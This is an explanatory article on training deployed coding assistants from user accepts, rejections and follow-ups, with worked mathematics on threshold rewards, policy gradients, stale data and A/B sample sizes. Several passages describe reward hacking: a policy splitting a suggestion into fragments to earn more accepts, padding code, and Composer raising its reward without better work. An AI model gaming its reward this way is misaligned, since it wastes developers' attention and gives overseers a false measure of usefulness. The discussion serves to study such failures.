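# How deployed coding assistants learn from their users, and why the reward is hard to design

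## How a coding assistant can learn from its users

A coding assistant is a program that uses a language model to write or change source code for a software developer. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Most training happens before release, on public code, examples that people wrote for the purpose, and practice tasks that a computer can check. Some companies keep adjusting the weights after release, based on whether users accept a suggestion, delete it a minute later, or write back that it broke something.

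These reactions are appealing as training data partly because ordinary use already produces them, and partly because they come from real developers. A company can realistically simulate a developer's computer for a model to practise on, but simulating the developer is much harder. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give this difficulty as their reason for training on real use at Cursor, a code-editor company that SpaceX acquired in August 2026.

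### Inline suggestions and coding agents

Inline suggestions appear in the editor while the developer types. The familiar kind is a completion, which continues the line in grey text after the cursor. The developer can press Tab to insert it, press Escape to dismiss it, or ignore it by continuing to type. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its assistant Copilot, the developer can also accept just part of a suggestion, and nothing enters the file without an explicit accept. Another kind, the next edit suggestion, proposes a change to existing code, near the cursor or far from it. For example, after a developer adds a parameter to a function, the assistant may offer to update the lines that use the function. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the developer presses Tab once to jump to the proposed change and again to accept it.

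A developer can give a coding agent a whole task in ordinary words, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to complete it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and the developer can interrupt at any point. The developer reviews the changes afterwards. VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* describes Keep and Undo buttons beside each edit, so a developer who finds one bad edit among ten can undo it and keep the other nine. The developer usually commits the remaining edits, which records them in the project's history.

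For learning, the important difference between inline suggestions and agents is how much work one user reaction covers. An inline suggestion is often a line or two, and the user reacts within seconds. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone reacts, and users who complain at the end rarely identify the step that caused the problem. Working out which of many steps or outputs led to a good or bad reaction is called credit assignment.

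### One interaction, from request to new model

Suppose a developer adds a `currency` parameter to a function called `format_price`. The editor sends the model the code around the cursor and the recent edits. From this context, the model computes a probability for each possible output, including showing nothing, and the program picks one. Here it picks an edit that adds `currency` to a call to the function further down. In reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind this kind of training, the model in this role is called the policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given situation.

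When a developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, the editor logs the keypress, and it can log much more. Augment Code's *Reinforcement Learning from Developer Behaviors* describes a system that captures the project's full content and the editor's state at regular intervals, and stores the developer's work as a sequence of text changes. Engineers can later use these records to reconstruct the moment when a suggestion appeared.

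Next, a program turns the log entry into a reward, the number that training is designed to increase. A crude rule would give 1 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a dismissed one and 0 when no suggestion appeared. The training algorithm uses a large batch of entries to adjust the weights so that high-reward outputs become more likely in similar situations and low-reward ones less likely. Because all users share the same weights, one developer's Tab press very slightly affects everyone else's suggestions.

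The result is a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model. It may have become worse at something the reward does not measure, so engineers run regression tests, which check that the model still handles the cases it should. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by teams at Microsoft, describes a first screen of only 19 cases, which the engineers chose from failures they had already seen. A stricter check is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares outcomes. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source version of the loop, requires the new model to beat the old one's acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, in an A/B test before deployment.

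If the checkpoint passes, it replaces the old model, and users' reactions to it supply the next batch of data. This repeated updating of a deployed model from interactions with its current version is called online learning. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a round takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Cursor's inline suggestions. A round for the company's coding agent takes about five hours. Cursor keeps the rounds short because its training method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being updated. After an update, the logged reactions belong to the previous version, so Cursor has to deploy the new version to collect more on-policy data.

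The crude reward rule can be exploited. Suppose a developer has typed `def area(width, height):`. A helpful policy gives most of its probability to `return width * height` and earns 1 if the developer accepts it. Another policy might offer `return`, then `width *`, then `height`. Each fragment is almost certainly right, so the developer presses Tab three times, and the same line of code earns 3. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways the designers did not intend, without doing the task better. Training can produce this behavior without anyone programming it. If short fragments turn up by chance and earn more, each update makes them more frequent. The designers could count accepted characters instead of accepts, but then padded code would earn more than concise code.

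### What users' reactions reveal

Products can record several kinds of user reaction. All of those below except thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are implicit feedback, which users give without being asked to rate anything.

| Reaction | When it arrives | An innocent reason why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Within seconds for an inline suggestion; at review for an agent's edit | The developer accepts first and reads afterwards |
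| Dismiss | Within seconds for an inline suggestion; at review for an agent's edit | The suggestion appeared just as the developer resumed typing |
| Ignore | Within seconds | The developer already knew what to type and never looked |
| Later deletion | Seconds to weeks | The code was fine, but the plan changed |
| Commit | Minutes to days | The developer commits a batch of files without rereading every line |
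| Follow-up message | Minutes to hours | The complaint concerns a requirement the developer forgot to mention |
| Thumbs up or down | Whenever the user chooses, if at all | Mainly delighted or annoyed users bother to click |

Researchers have measured some of these distortions. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that when programmers accepted a suggestion while putting off thinking about it, they began checking the code immediately afterwards in 53.2% of cases, so they had pressed Tab before judging it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) studied an assistant for IT automation files. It compared each accepted suggestion with the user's later version, since a user may accept a suggestion and then rewrite it entirely. The paper proposes a stricter count, which includes an accepted suggestion only if the user edits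 less than half of it and leaves its critical parts alone. By that count, the acceptance rate was 49.08%.

The Keep button on an agent's edits has a similar weakness. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the editor automatically marks edits as kept when a developer stages them (selects them for the next commit). Changes that an agent makes through terminal commands do not appear in the list of edits.

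Dismissals depend heavily on timing. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, changed only how long their assistant waited before showing a suggestion. Acceptance rose from 4.9% with no delay to 18.6% with a delay that adapted to each developer's recent behaviour, and the share of suggestions that developers rejected without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. Only nine developers used the tool enough to be included, and the delays were tested in successive phases, so growing familiarity may explain some of the rise. Still, a reward computed from the no-delay logs would have penalised the model's code for the editor's bad timing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports firmer evidence from a randomised experiment. Microsoft kept the model fixed but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, and dismissals per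 user fell by 22.40%.

Whether a developer accepts a suggestion also depends on habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted and rejected suggestions differed significantly in the past acceptance rates of the developer and the project, so the same code can get a reward of 1 from one developer and −1 from another.

Retention is how much accepted or agent-written code is still there after a set time or at commit. It helps detect hasty accepts because it drops when a developer presses Tab, reads the code and then removes it. Microsoft's experiments measure retention after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes, which is long enough to catch a change of mind but too short to catch a bug that surfaces the next day.

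### Retraining on logs, simulated training and memory

An assistant can improve with use or between releases without online learning. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent by its weights, θ, and whatever else it carries from task to task, M, such as stored notes or reusable instructions. This description helps distinguish the cases, because feedback can change θ, M or both.

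Periodic retraining on stored logs changes θ slowly, because a company collects records over a long period, filters them and then uses them to train a later model. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced in March that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from individual Copilot plans unless users opted out. The data can include outputs that users accepted or modified, the surrounding code and thumbs ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reports higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. This is a form of learning from users, but the logged outputs come from earlier models, so the data are not on-policy for the model being trained. Permission to train on user data also does not imply that the company updates its deployed model every few hours.

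Simulated training also changes θ, but it needs no live user. It uses reinforcement learning on constructed coding tasks, where the reward comes from tests or from a grader, which is a language model or set of rules that scores outputs. In SWE-RL, an early example that *Cadence* (2026) describes, the reward measures how closely the model's change resembles the known correct one. The model can also attempt the same task many times, which a live user would not tolerate. For Copilot's inline model, Microsoft's engineers had the model attempt each task eight times and had a grader pass or fail each attempt. The same engineers tuned the grader's instructions against users' recorded acceptances and rejections, so users can still influence simulated training indirectly, through the standard the grader applies.

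Memory changes M and leaves θ as it is. The assistant stores text, such as "this project uses tabs" or a correction from last week, and reads it back in later sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads a file of instructions called CLAUDE.md and also keeps an automatic memory. *TellOnce* (2026) let an agent accumulate lessons from a simulated user over 60 tasks and then tested it on 49 others. Memory modestly raised scores on the first version the agent delivered, from 36.4 to 38.2 with one underlying model and from 37.0 to 38.6 with another. To a user, an assistant that stops repeating a mistake looks the same whether its weights or its notes have changed. But an improvement stored in notes is lost if the notes are deleted, and it reaches only the users who share them.

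### Reward design and sample efficiency

The online loop is hard to run well because the reward is difficult to design and sample efficiency is low. Designing the reward means turning "help the developer" into a number that a program can compute from keypresses, deletions and messages. Training optimizes only that number, so when a higher number doesn't mean more help, more training can make the assistant worse. Sample efficiency is how much a model improves per interaction used for training. A user reacts once to a single output, and the reaction may show that the output was poor without showing what a better one would have looked like. Tan and colleagues call this limitation an exploration bottleneck. Even with on-policy data, Jackson and colleagues find the training signal noisy and need large batches to see progress. Addressing one problem can also worsen the other. Tab presses are plentiful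 but reveal little about what developers want. Better evidence, such as whether code is still in the project a month later, arrives when the model that wrote it may be many checkpoints out of date.

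## The mathematics of learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

A company can use its records of accepted and dismissed suggestions without changing the language model. The older method trains a second, much smaller model to predict whether the developer will accept a suggestion, and the editor shows nothing when the predicted probability is low.

### Predicting acceptance and hiding weak suggestions

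GitHub Copilot had a filter of this kind in 2022. Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the Copilot extension for VS Code and described it in *copilot internals*. Before requesting an inline suggestion, the extension computed a "contextual filter score" from 11 features, including the programming language, the developer's reaction to the previous suggestion and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 15%, the extension did not call the language model. This saved computing time, but the score could not depend on the suggestion itself, which had not been generated yet.

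The score came from logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a number z, and converts z into a value between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A closing bracket before the cursor had a weight of −0.999, and an opening bracket had a weight of 0.932. Suppose the other terms in z add up to −1. After `)`, z is about −2 and the score is 12%, so the extension makes no request. After `(`, z is about −0.07 and the score is 48%, so the extension makes a request. This makes sense because a developer who has just opened a bracket still has something to type.

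GitHub has not said what it trained the score to predict. Jackson and colleagues' "best guess" is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion if one appears. GitHub later announced "enhanced contextual filtering" in *Smarter, more efficient coding*.

The 15% looks arbitrary, but the time that a suggestion costs and saves implies a cut-off. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive one. Let W be the time a developer needs to write the code by hand, V the time to read the suggestion, L any time spent waiting for it, E the time to edit it after accepting, and p the chance of acceptance. Without a suggestion the code takes W. With one it takes, in slightly simplified form, L + V + pE + (1 − p)W. The suggestion saves time when the second quantity is smaller, which rearranges to

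p > (V + L) / (W − E)

If reading takes 2 seconds, editing 4 and writing 12, with no waiting time, the cut-off is 2/(12 − 4), or 25%. The right cut-off therefore changes from moment to moment, and is low for a tedious block of code and high for three characters that the developer could type faster than read. These times are hard to predict. The best model that Mozannar and colleagues could build for reading time explained 13% of its variation, so they instead estimated p and compared it with fixed cut-offs.

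Their data covered 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. In a retrospective test, the filter could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. The other 8.7% made up about a fifth of all accepted suggestions, because programmers accepted only 22.5% of suggestions in the test data. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the acceptance rate would have risen to 45.6%, and expect this to be an overestimate. Subtracting the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden gives a rate of about 38%. A more cautious setting would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions and lost about 6% of the accepted ones.

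Some of the factors that affect whether a programmer accepts a suggestion are missing from the log. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or looking something up. The predictor was right 83.6% of the time with those labels and 61.9% without them.

A filter that works on old logs can also perform poorly in live use. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, retrained a Copilot-style filter on data from their own completion tool. In a live test with 34 developers, 0.62% of completions were accepted with the filter and 1.42% without it. Accepts were so rare that a few enthusiastic users could have moved either figure. The filter was also trained for a goal other than acceptance, since its training data counted every completion a developer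 had requested by hand as worth showing, whether or not the developer accepted it.

### A reward with a threshold

A filter can only remove suggestions, however well it predicts. Jackson and colleagues wanted the model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they built the cut-off into the reward.

Let t be the lowest chance of acceptance at which a suggestion is worth showing. The reward is 1 − t for an accept, −t for a reject and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

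p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive exactly when p is greater than t. In Jackson and colleagues' example, t is 0.25, so an accept earns 0.75 and a reject loses 0.25, which means one accept offsets three rejects. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so a policy that maximises reward will show nothing instead. The cruder rule of 1, −1 and 0 has the same form with t at 0.5 and all the numbers doubled, so it would train a model to withhold any suggestion with less than an even chance of acceptance.

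The model never has to output p. Jackson and colleagues presume that it learns during training to represent p internally, or at least whether p exceeds 25%.

The threshold does not account for the length of a suggestion. If developers accept the fragment `return` 95% of the time and the complete line 80% of the time, the fragment earns 0.70 on average and the line 0.55. Unlike this illustration, Cursor's real reward accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code and showing more suggestions there.

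### The policy gradient theorem

The reward scores outputs after the fact. To learn from it, the training program has to work out how to change millions or billions of weights so that the average reward rises. It cannot calculate how a developer's reaction depends on the weights, because it has no formula for the developer. The policy gradient theorem gets round this. For a single suggestion it reads

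∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

- θ is the list of the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with them.
- ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest.
- s is the situation: the code around the cursor and the recent edits.
- a is the output, which may be an edit or nothing.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to output a in situation s.
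- R(s, a) is the reward that followed.
- E is the average over the situations that come up and the outputs that the policy itself picks.

The proof of this simple case starts from the average reward in a given situation s, which is the sum of π(a | s) · R over all possible outputs a, where R is the reward. Only π depends on the weights, and the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π = π · ∇ log π. The gradient is therefore the sum of π · R · ∇ log π. Because each term is weighted by its probability π, this sum is the average of R · ∇ log π over the policy's own outputs. The reward is recorded in the logged data, and the program can compute ∇ log π from the model.

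*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, proves a general version for long sequences of actions. This version replaces the immediate reward with the total reward expected after taking action a. A new policy also leads to new situations, since every accepted edit changes the code that the next suggestion has to fit. The formula needs no term for that effect, which makes it practical to estimate from samples.

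A very small policy shows the arithmetic. It has one situation, one weight θ and two possible outputs, which are showing a particular edit and showing nothing. The probability of showing the edit is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), so it is 50% when θ starts at 0. The value of ∇ log π for showing the edit is one minus that probability, or 0.5. If the edit appears and the developer accepts it, the reward is 0.75, and multiplying the two gives 0.375. With a learning rate (the size of the step) of 1, θ rises to 0.375 and the probability of showing the edit next time rises to 59%. If the developer had rejected the edit, the product would have been −0.125 and the probability would have dropped to 47%. If nothing had appeared, the reward would have been 0 and the weight would not have changed.

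If developers accept this edit 40% of the time, the average update is

0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.125) = 0.0375

The policy learns to show the edit more often even though most developers reject it, which is correct for a threshold of 25%. But individual updates vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, nearly five times the average update. Even for this policy, which has one weight and makes one decision, it takes around 90 interactions before the average update is two standard errors above zero. If the true acceptance rate were 26%, just over the threshold, it would take about 15,000.

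Engineers reduce the scatter by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward expected in that situation, so that the weights change only when a result is better or worse than expected. Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the output. A popular method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. That suits simulated training, but live training has to use a rougher baseline, such as an average over the batch or a learned prediction.

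### Why old data misleads

The average in the theorem is over outputs from the current policy, so the method needs on-policy data. Suppose the model can offer edit A, which developers accept 30% of the time, or edit B, which they accept 50% of the time. With t at 0.25, the average reward is 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. The old version offered A nine times out of ten, and the new version offers each half the time. Data from the new version would give an average update of 0.05 towards B. In the old log, A appears nine times as often as B, and since A's average reward is also positive, the same formula gives an update of 0.01 towards A, the worse edit. A baseline equal to the log's average reward would correct the direction in this small example, but the update would still be only about a third of its proper size.

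The standard correction is importance weighting, which weights each logged example by the probability of that output under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Here each B counts 5 times and each A about 0.56 times, and the average update is again exactly 0.05.

The weights vary widely for real suggestions because a model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of a word or of code, and the probability of a suggestion is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes each of 20 tokens 1.1 times as likely, the suggestion's weight is 1.1^20, or about 6.7. If it makes each one 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.12. Small shifts in the model therefore produce a batch in which a few examples have large weights and most have weights near zero.

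Effective sample size measures how much information remains when the weights are uneven. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose one of ten suggestions has a weight of 6.7 and the other nine share the remaining 3.3 equally. The effective sample size is then about 2.2, so the ten logged reactions carry roughly as much information as two new ones. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit of n × e^(−D), where n is the number of logged examples and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A thousand old examples carry at most as much information as 368 new ones at a divergence of 1, and at most as much as 50 at a divergence of 3.

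Experiments on tasks with automatic scoring support this. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics, using data up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first, and then the model's accuracy dropped sharply. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in one smaller model, the error in reweighted updates began to grow when the effective sample size fell to half the batch. Stale data can also hurt training without causing a collapse. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing older data slowed early learning. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for every algorithm tested.

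How far the policy has moved since it produced the data matters more than the data's age in hours, which is only a rough guide to that movement. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates the data. Training stayed stable as long as the product of the two was below a roughly constant limit. A company that refreshes its data half as often can therefore compensate by halving the learning rate, though the model will then learn more slowly.

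Old data still has some value. Ma and colleagues kept past examples but sampled them exponentially less often as they aged, and this beat purely on-policy training by 46% on a question-answering task with web-style search. Replay without this age discount made results worse. Engineers can also cap the weights, which Lambert describes as accepting a small bias in return for less noise. Huang and colleagues found that capping was not enough for very stale data. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a better baseline, and it kept training stable with data 128 updates old. Cursor's frequent redeployment is the cleanest solution, but these results suggest it is not the only workable one. However, none of the experiments involved live users, whose projects and habits also change as the data ages.

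### Suggestions the developer never sees

Fresh data is also incomplete, because when the policy shows nothing, nobody finds out whether the developer would have accepted the suggestion. Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) credits the original puzzle to Helmbold and colleagues in 1992. In the puzzle, a learner in a packaging plant judges apples by their appearance and finds out whether one is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) gives the formal condition that the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1. For a code assistant, predicting 1 means showing the suggestion.

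Because of this gap, the model corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. If it overrates a kind of suggestion, developers reject it and the model learns to show it less. If it underrates one, it stops showing it and gets no more evidence about it. Suppose developers accept a certain kind of edit 30% of the time, above a 25% threshold. The chance that the first ten developers all reject it is 2.8%. Among a thousand such kinds of edit, about 28 would start with ten straight rejections, and a model that responded by withholding them would have little chance to recover. In the one-weight policy above, the average update is π(1 − π)(p − t), where π is the probability of showing the edit. The update is about 25 times smaller when π is 1% than when it is 50%.

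Filters have the same weakness. Mozannar and colleagues could check their filter's choices only because Copilot had already shown users the suggestions being filtered. Once a filter is running, new logs contain no user reactions to the suggestions it hides.

The usual remedy is to show some unpromising suggestions anyway. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm of this type from Helmbold and colleagues, which tastes a random sample of the apples it would otherwise reject. With a threshold of 25%, showing a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance lowers the reward by 0.15 on average and takes a moment of the developer's attention. If the assistant shows only 1% of the suggestions it would otherwise hide, each reaction must carry the weight of a hundred cases, and such large weights bring back the noise. Statistical corrections for missing reactions use the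 same kind of reweighting, and they cannot help with a suggestion that had no chance of being shown.

Developers sometimes reveal that they wanted help when the assistant offered none. In the tool that de Moor and colleagues studied, developers could request a completion with a keyboard shortcut, and 27.8% of the cases in the test set came from such requests. A request shows only that the developer wanted something at that point, and developers rejected many of the completions they requested.

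### How many reactions a comparison needs

Suppose a new checkpoint really does raise the acceptance rate from 25% to 25.5%. To detect this in an A/B test, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size. The answer is about 120,000 suggestions in each group. Because the difference appears squared in the denominator, the number falls quickly for larger effects. A rise to 26% takes about 30,000, and a rise to 30% only about 1,250.

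The formula assumes that all reactions are independent, which is not true of reactions from the same developer. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, the developer's past acceptance ratio and the version of the editor were the two most important predictors. Mozannar and colleagues found a smaller effect when they added the programmer's identity to their model's inputs. The chance that the model ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one rose from 78.0% to 79.5%. But the inputs already included the programmer's previous five actions, which contain a good deal of information about habits.

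To allow for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of suggestions per developer and ρ is the correlation between two reactions from the same person. In the Microsoft data, m was about 315. Even a ρ of 0.02, assumed here for illustration, would make the multiplier 7.3, so each group would need about 860,000 suggestions from some 2,700 developers. Keeping the same people in the experiment for longer would help less and less, because one developer's reactions could never provide more information than 1/ρ, or 50, independent reactions.

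Cursor's inline model handles over 400 million requests a day, which is enough traffic for such tests even though many requests end with no suggestion. A small company may not have enough. Even a large company can't test every variant of the reward it would like to try if each variant needs its own trained model and its own group of users.

### One reaction for hundreds of steps

For a coding agent, a may be a whole session of many steps. The logarithm of the whole series' probability is the sum of the logarithms for the steps, so with a single reward at the end the update becomes

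R × (∇ log π(step 1) + ∇ log π(step 2) + … + ∇ log π(step T))

Every step receives the same R. If an agent takes 250 steps, breaks a configuration file at step 140 and gets a complaint at the end, training makes all 250 steps less likely, including the ones that found the right file and fixed the original bug. The update is still right on average, because the good steps also appear in successful runs, but it is very noisy, and the errors average out only over many sessions.

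The sample-size formula gives an idea of how severe this problem is. If correcting a flaw in an inline suggestion raises acceptance from 25% to 50%, about 55 suggestions in each group are enough to detect the improvement. Now suppose the flaw affects one step of an agent's session, and all 250 steps contribute equally to the user's verdict. Correcting it raises acceptance by only a 250th as much, from 25% to 25.1%, and detecting that takes about 2.9 million sessions in each group. Under this assumption, the number of sessions needed grows with the square of the number of steps. In real sessions, some steps matter much more than others. If the agent deletes the user's work at step 140, that will dominate the verdict, and training can teach the agent to avoid it from far fewer examples. Small misjudgements, such as reading the wrong file first or writing one test too few, hardly affect the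 verdict.

One partial remedy is to penalise only the steps that came before a user's complaint, since later steps cannot have caused it. A stronger remedy is a value function, a second model that predicts the final reward from each point in the session. If the prediction falls from 0.6 before step 140 to 0.2 after it, that step gets a score of −0.4, while neighbouring steps that barely change the prediction get scores near zero. According to Lambert, PPO, a widely used training algorithm, gives each token its own credit in this way, while GRPO normally gives every token in an output the same credit. Sutton and colleagues considered a learned value function essential for fast learning. But the value function has to learn from the same scarce verdicts, and its step-by-step scores are unreliable until it predicts those verdicts well.

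Long sessions also make the problem of stale data worse. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the importance weight for the whole output is about 21,000.

### What acceptance leaves out

All of this mathematics is about raising the average reward. Sutton and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated policy gradient steps settle at a point where no small change to the weights would raise the average reward further. The proof holds for any bounded reward, even one unrelated to code quality.

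Mozannar and colleagues tested what happens when predicted acceptance alone decides which suggestion to show. They trained a model to predict acceptance, then used it to score every possible beginning of the correct solution to each of 164 Python problems, from the first token to the complete code. All of these candidates were correct, so the complete solution would have helped most. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the top-scoring candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. There was no such preference for short candidates when the prompt contained only the task description. The model had also been trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short already. Even so, the result shows that the fragment problem can arise from real acceptance data.

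Rejections are an equally imperfect measure of usefulness. De Moor and colleagues give the example of a suggestion that reminds a developer of the right function but fills in the wrong arguments. The developer dismisses it and types the correct call without having to search for the function, but the log records a failure. More data would not correct for such rejections or for hasty accepts, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the acceptance rate more precise. A company has to measure something other than acceptance to find out whether the suggestions developers accept more often are also more useful to them.

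## What Cursor reports from training on live use

Cursor has published results for two models that it trained on users' reactions. In September 2025 it reported how often developers accepted suggestions from Cursor Tab, its inline model. In March 2026 it reported on whether edits by Composer, its coding agent, stayed in the code and whether users complained. The Composer report also describes two ways the model raised its reward without doing better work.

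### Fewer suggestions from Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles 400 million requests a day. At that rate, a training round of 1.5 to 2 hours spans roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Jackson and colleagues write that most other providers train on fixed datasets or on the judgements of paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

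The model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than the one it replaced, and developers accept its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, developers therefore accept only about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the gain comes from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

The size of that gain depends on the old model's acceptance rate, which Jackson and colleagues do not give. If it was 25%, 75 of every 100 suggestions from the old model were unwanted. In the same situations, the new model would show 79 suggestions, about 54 of them unwanted, which is a drop of 28%. The drop would be 23% if the old acceptance rate was 10%, and 36% if it was 40%.

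Training with a threshold reward should produce this pattern. Suppose developers accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions. With the simple reward of 0.75 for an accept and −0.25 for a reject, the total reward would be 5. If the new model made 79 suggestions and developers accepted about 30 of them, the total would be 10.6, about twice as high for almost the same number of accepted suggestions.

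A separate filter might have achieved much of this. Removing 21% of the suggestions, but none that a developer would have accepted, would raise the acceptance rate by 27%. Real filters, including the one Mozannar and colleagues tested, also hide some good suggestions. Cursor's new model probably does too, so its other suggestions must have gained enough accepts to make up for those lost.

Those extra accepts may mean the model's predictions improved. But developers may also look more carefully at each suggestion when fewer appear, or the new suggestions may be shorter and easier to accept. Cursor's real reward accounts for size, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how much code developers accepted or kept. They also don't say whether they compared the two models in a randomised test.

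### RLinf's version without users

In October 2025 the RLinf team, which develops an open-source system for reinforcement learning, rebuilt Cursor's loop for inline suggestions. They connected it to Continue, an open-source coding assistant that runs inside VS Code. Continue did not report users' reactions, so the team modified it to send `accepted=True` when the developer presses Tab, and `accepted=False` if the developer makes another edit or 10 seconds pass without a Tab press.

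The 10-second rule counts ignored suggestions as rejections. It records a rejection when a developer leaves the desk for a minute with a suggestion on the screen, or types out the suggested line by hand. RLinf also describes only two outcomes, accept and reject. Cursor's reward has a third, for showing nothing, which is how Cursor's model learned when not to make a suggestion.

RLinf chose a simplified form of PPO because GRPO needs several answers to the same request. This version has no value function and uses the reward itself to judge each suggestion, which makes the updates noisier. PPO keeps updates small by no longer rewarding a change once the new policy's probability for an output has moved too far from the old policy's. RLinf also set a low learning rate, 0.000002, because a higher one might have made the model forget what it had learned.

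RLinf trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. It used about 4,000 Python examples, each with a gap in the middle for the model to fill, and kept 1,000 of them for testing. Since RLinf lacked enough real users, it used the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 to score each completion from 0 to 10. The average test score rose from 4.53 to 6.90 after training. The 32-billion-weight model in the same family scored 6.55 without this training.

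RLinf's experiment shows that reinforcement learning can greatly raise the scores a small model gets from a consistent grader, but it leaves most of the difficulties of live training untested. Users can accept a completion before reading it, which a grader never does, and an accept or a reject carries less information than a score out of 10. The same kind of grader also supplied the test scores, and RLinf did not check the completions by running them against tests, so part of the gain may reflect what DeepSeek scores highly rather than more useful code.

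It is also unclear which algorithm produced the score of 6.90. RLinf attributes the gain to online learning, but it also ran an offline GRPO experiment with eight answers per request. RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, a set of instructions for running the code, uses PPO with real user reactions from Continue and GRPO with the grader. If the published score came from GRPO, it does not measure the algorithm RLinf designed for live users.

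### Composer's training cycle and test results

For Composer, Cursor needed signals other than a Tab press. It derives the rewards for each training cycle from billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Before deployment, it runs regression tests that include CursorBench, its own benchmark of software tasks.

Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Short cycles keep the data on-policy, and Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it improves the objective. For example, if users like shorter explanations only up to a point, training on their reactions to a wordy old checkpoint would keep pushing for shorter explanations even after the current checkpoint had become too terse.

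In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Cursor found that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and that users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Users also waited 10.3% less time for the model. These measures are closer to what developers want than a Tab press is, and a randomised comparison can separate the model's effect from changes in its users or their projects.

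The figures are hard to interpret because Jackson and colleagues give no baselines, sample sizes or confidence intervals. They also do not say how long an edit had to survive to count as persistent, or how they identified a dissatisfied message. If the percentages are relative changes and 10% of users' follow-ups were dissatisfied before, the share would have fallen to about 9.7%. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, detecting that difference would take about 142,000 independent follow-ups in each group. If 80% of edits persisted before, the share would have risen to 81.8%, and detecting that would take about 7,300 edits in each group. Cursor may well have had this much data, but readers cannot calculate how much of either change could be due to chance.

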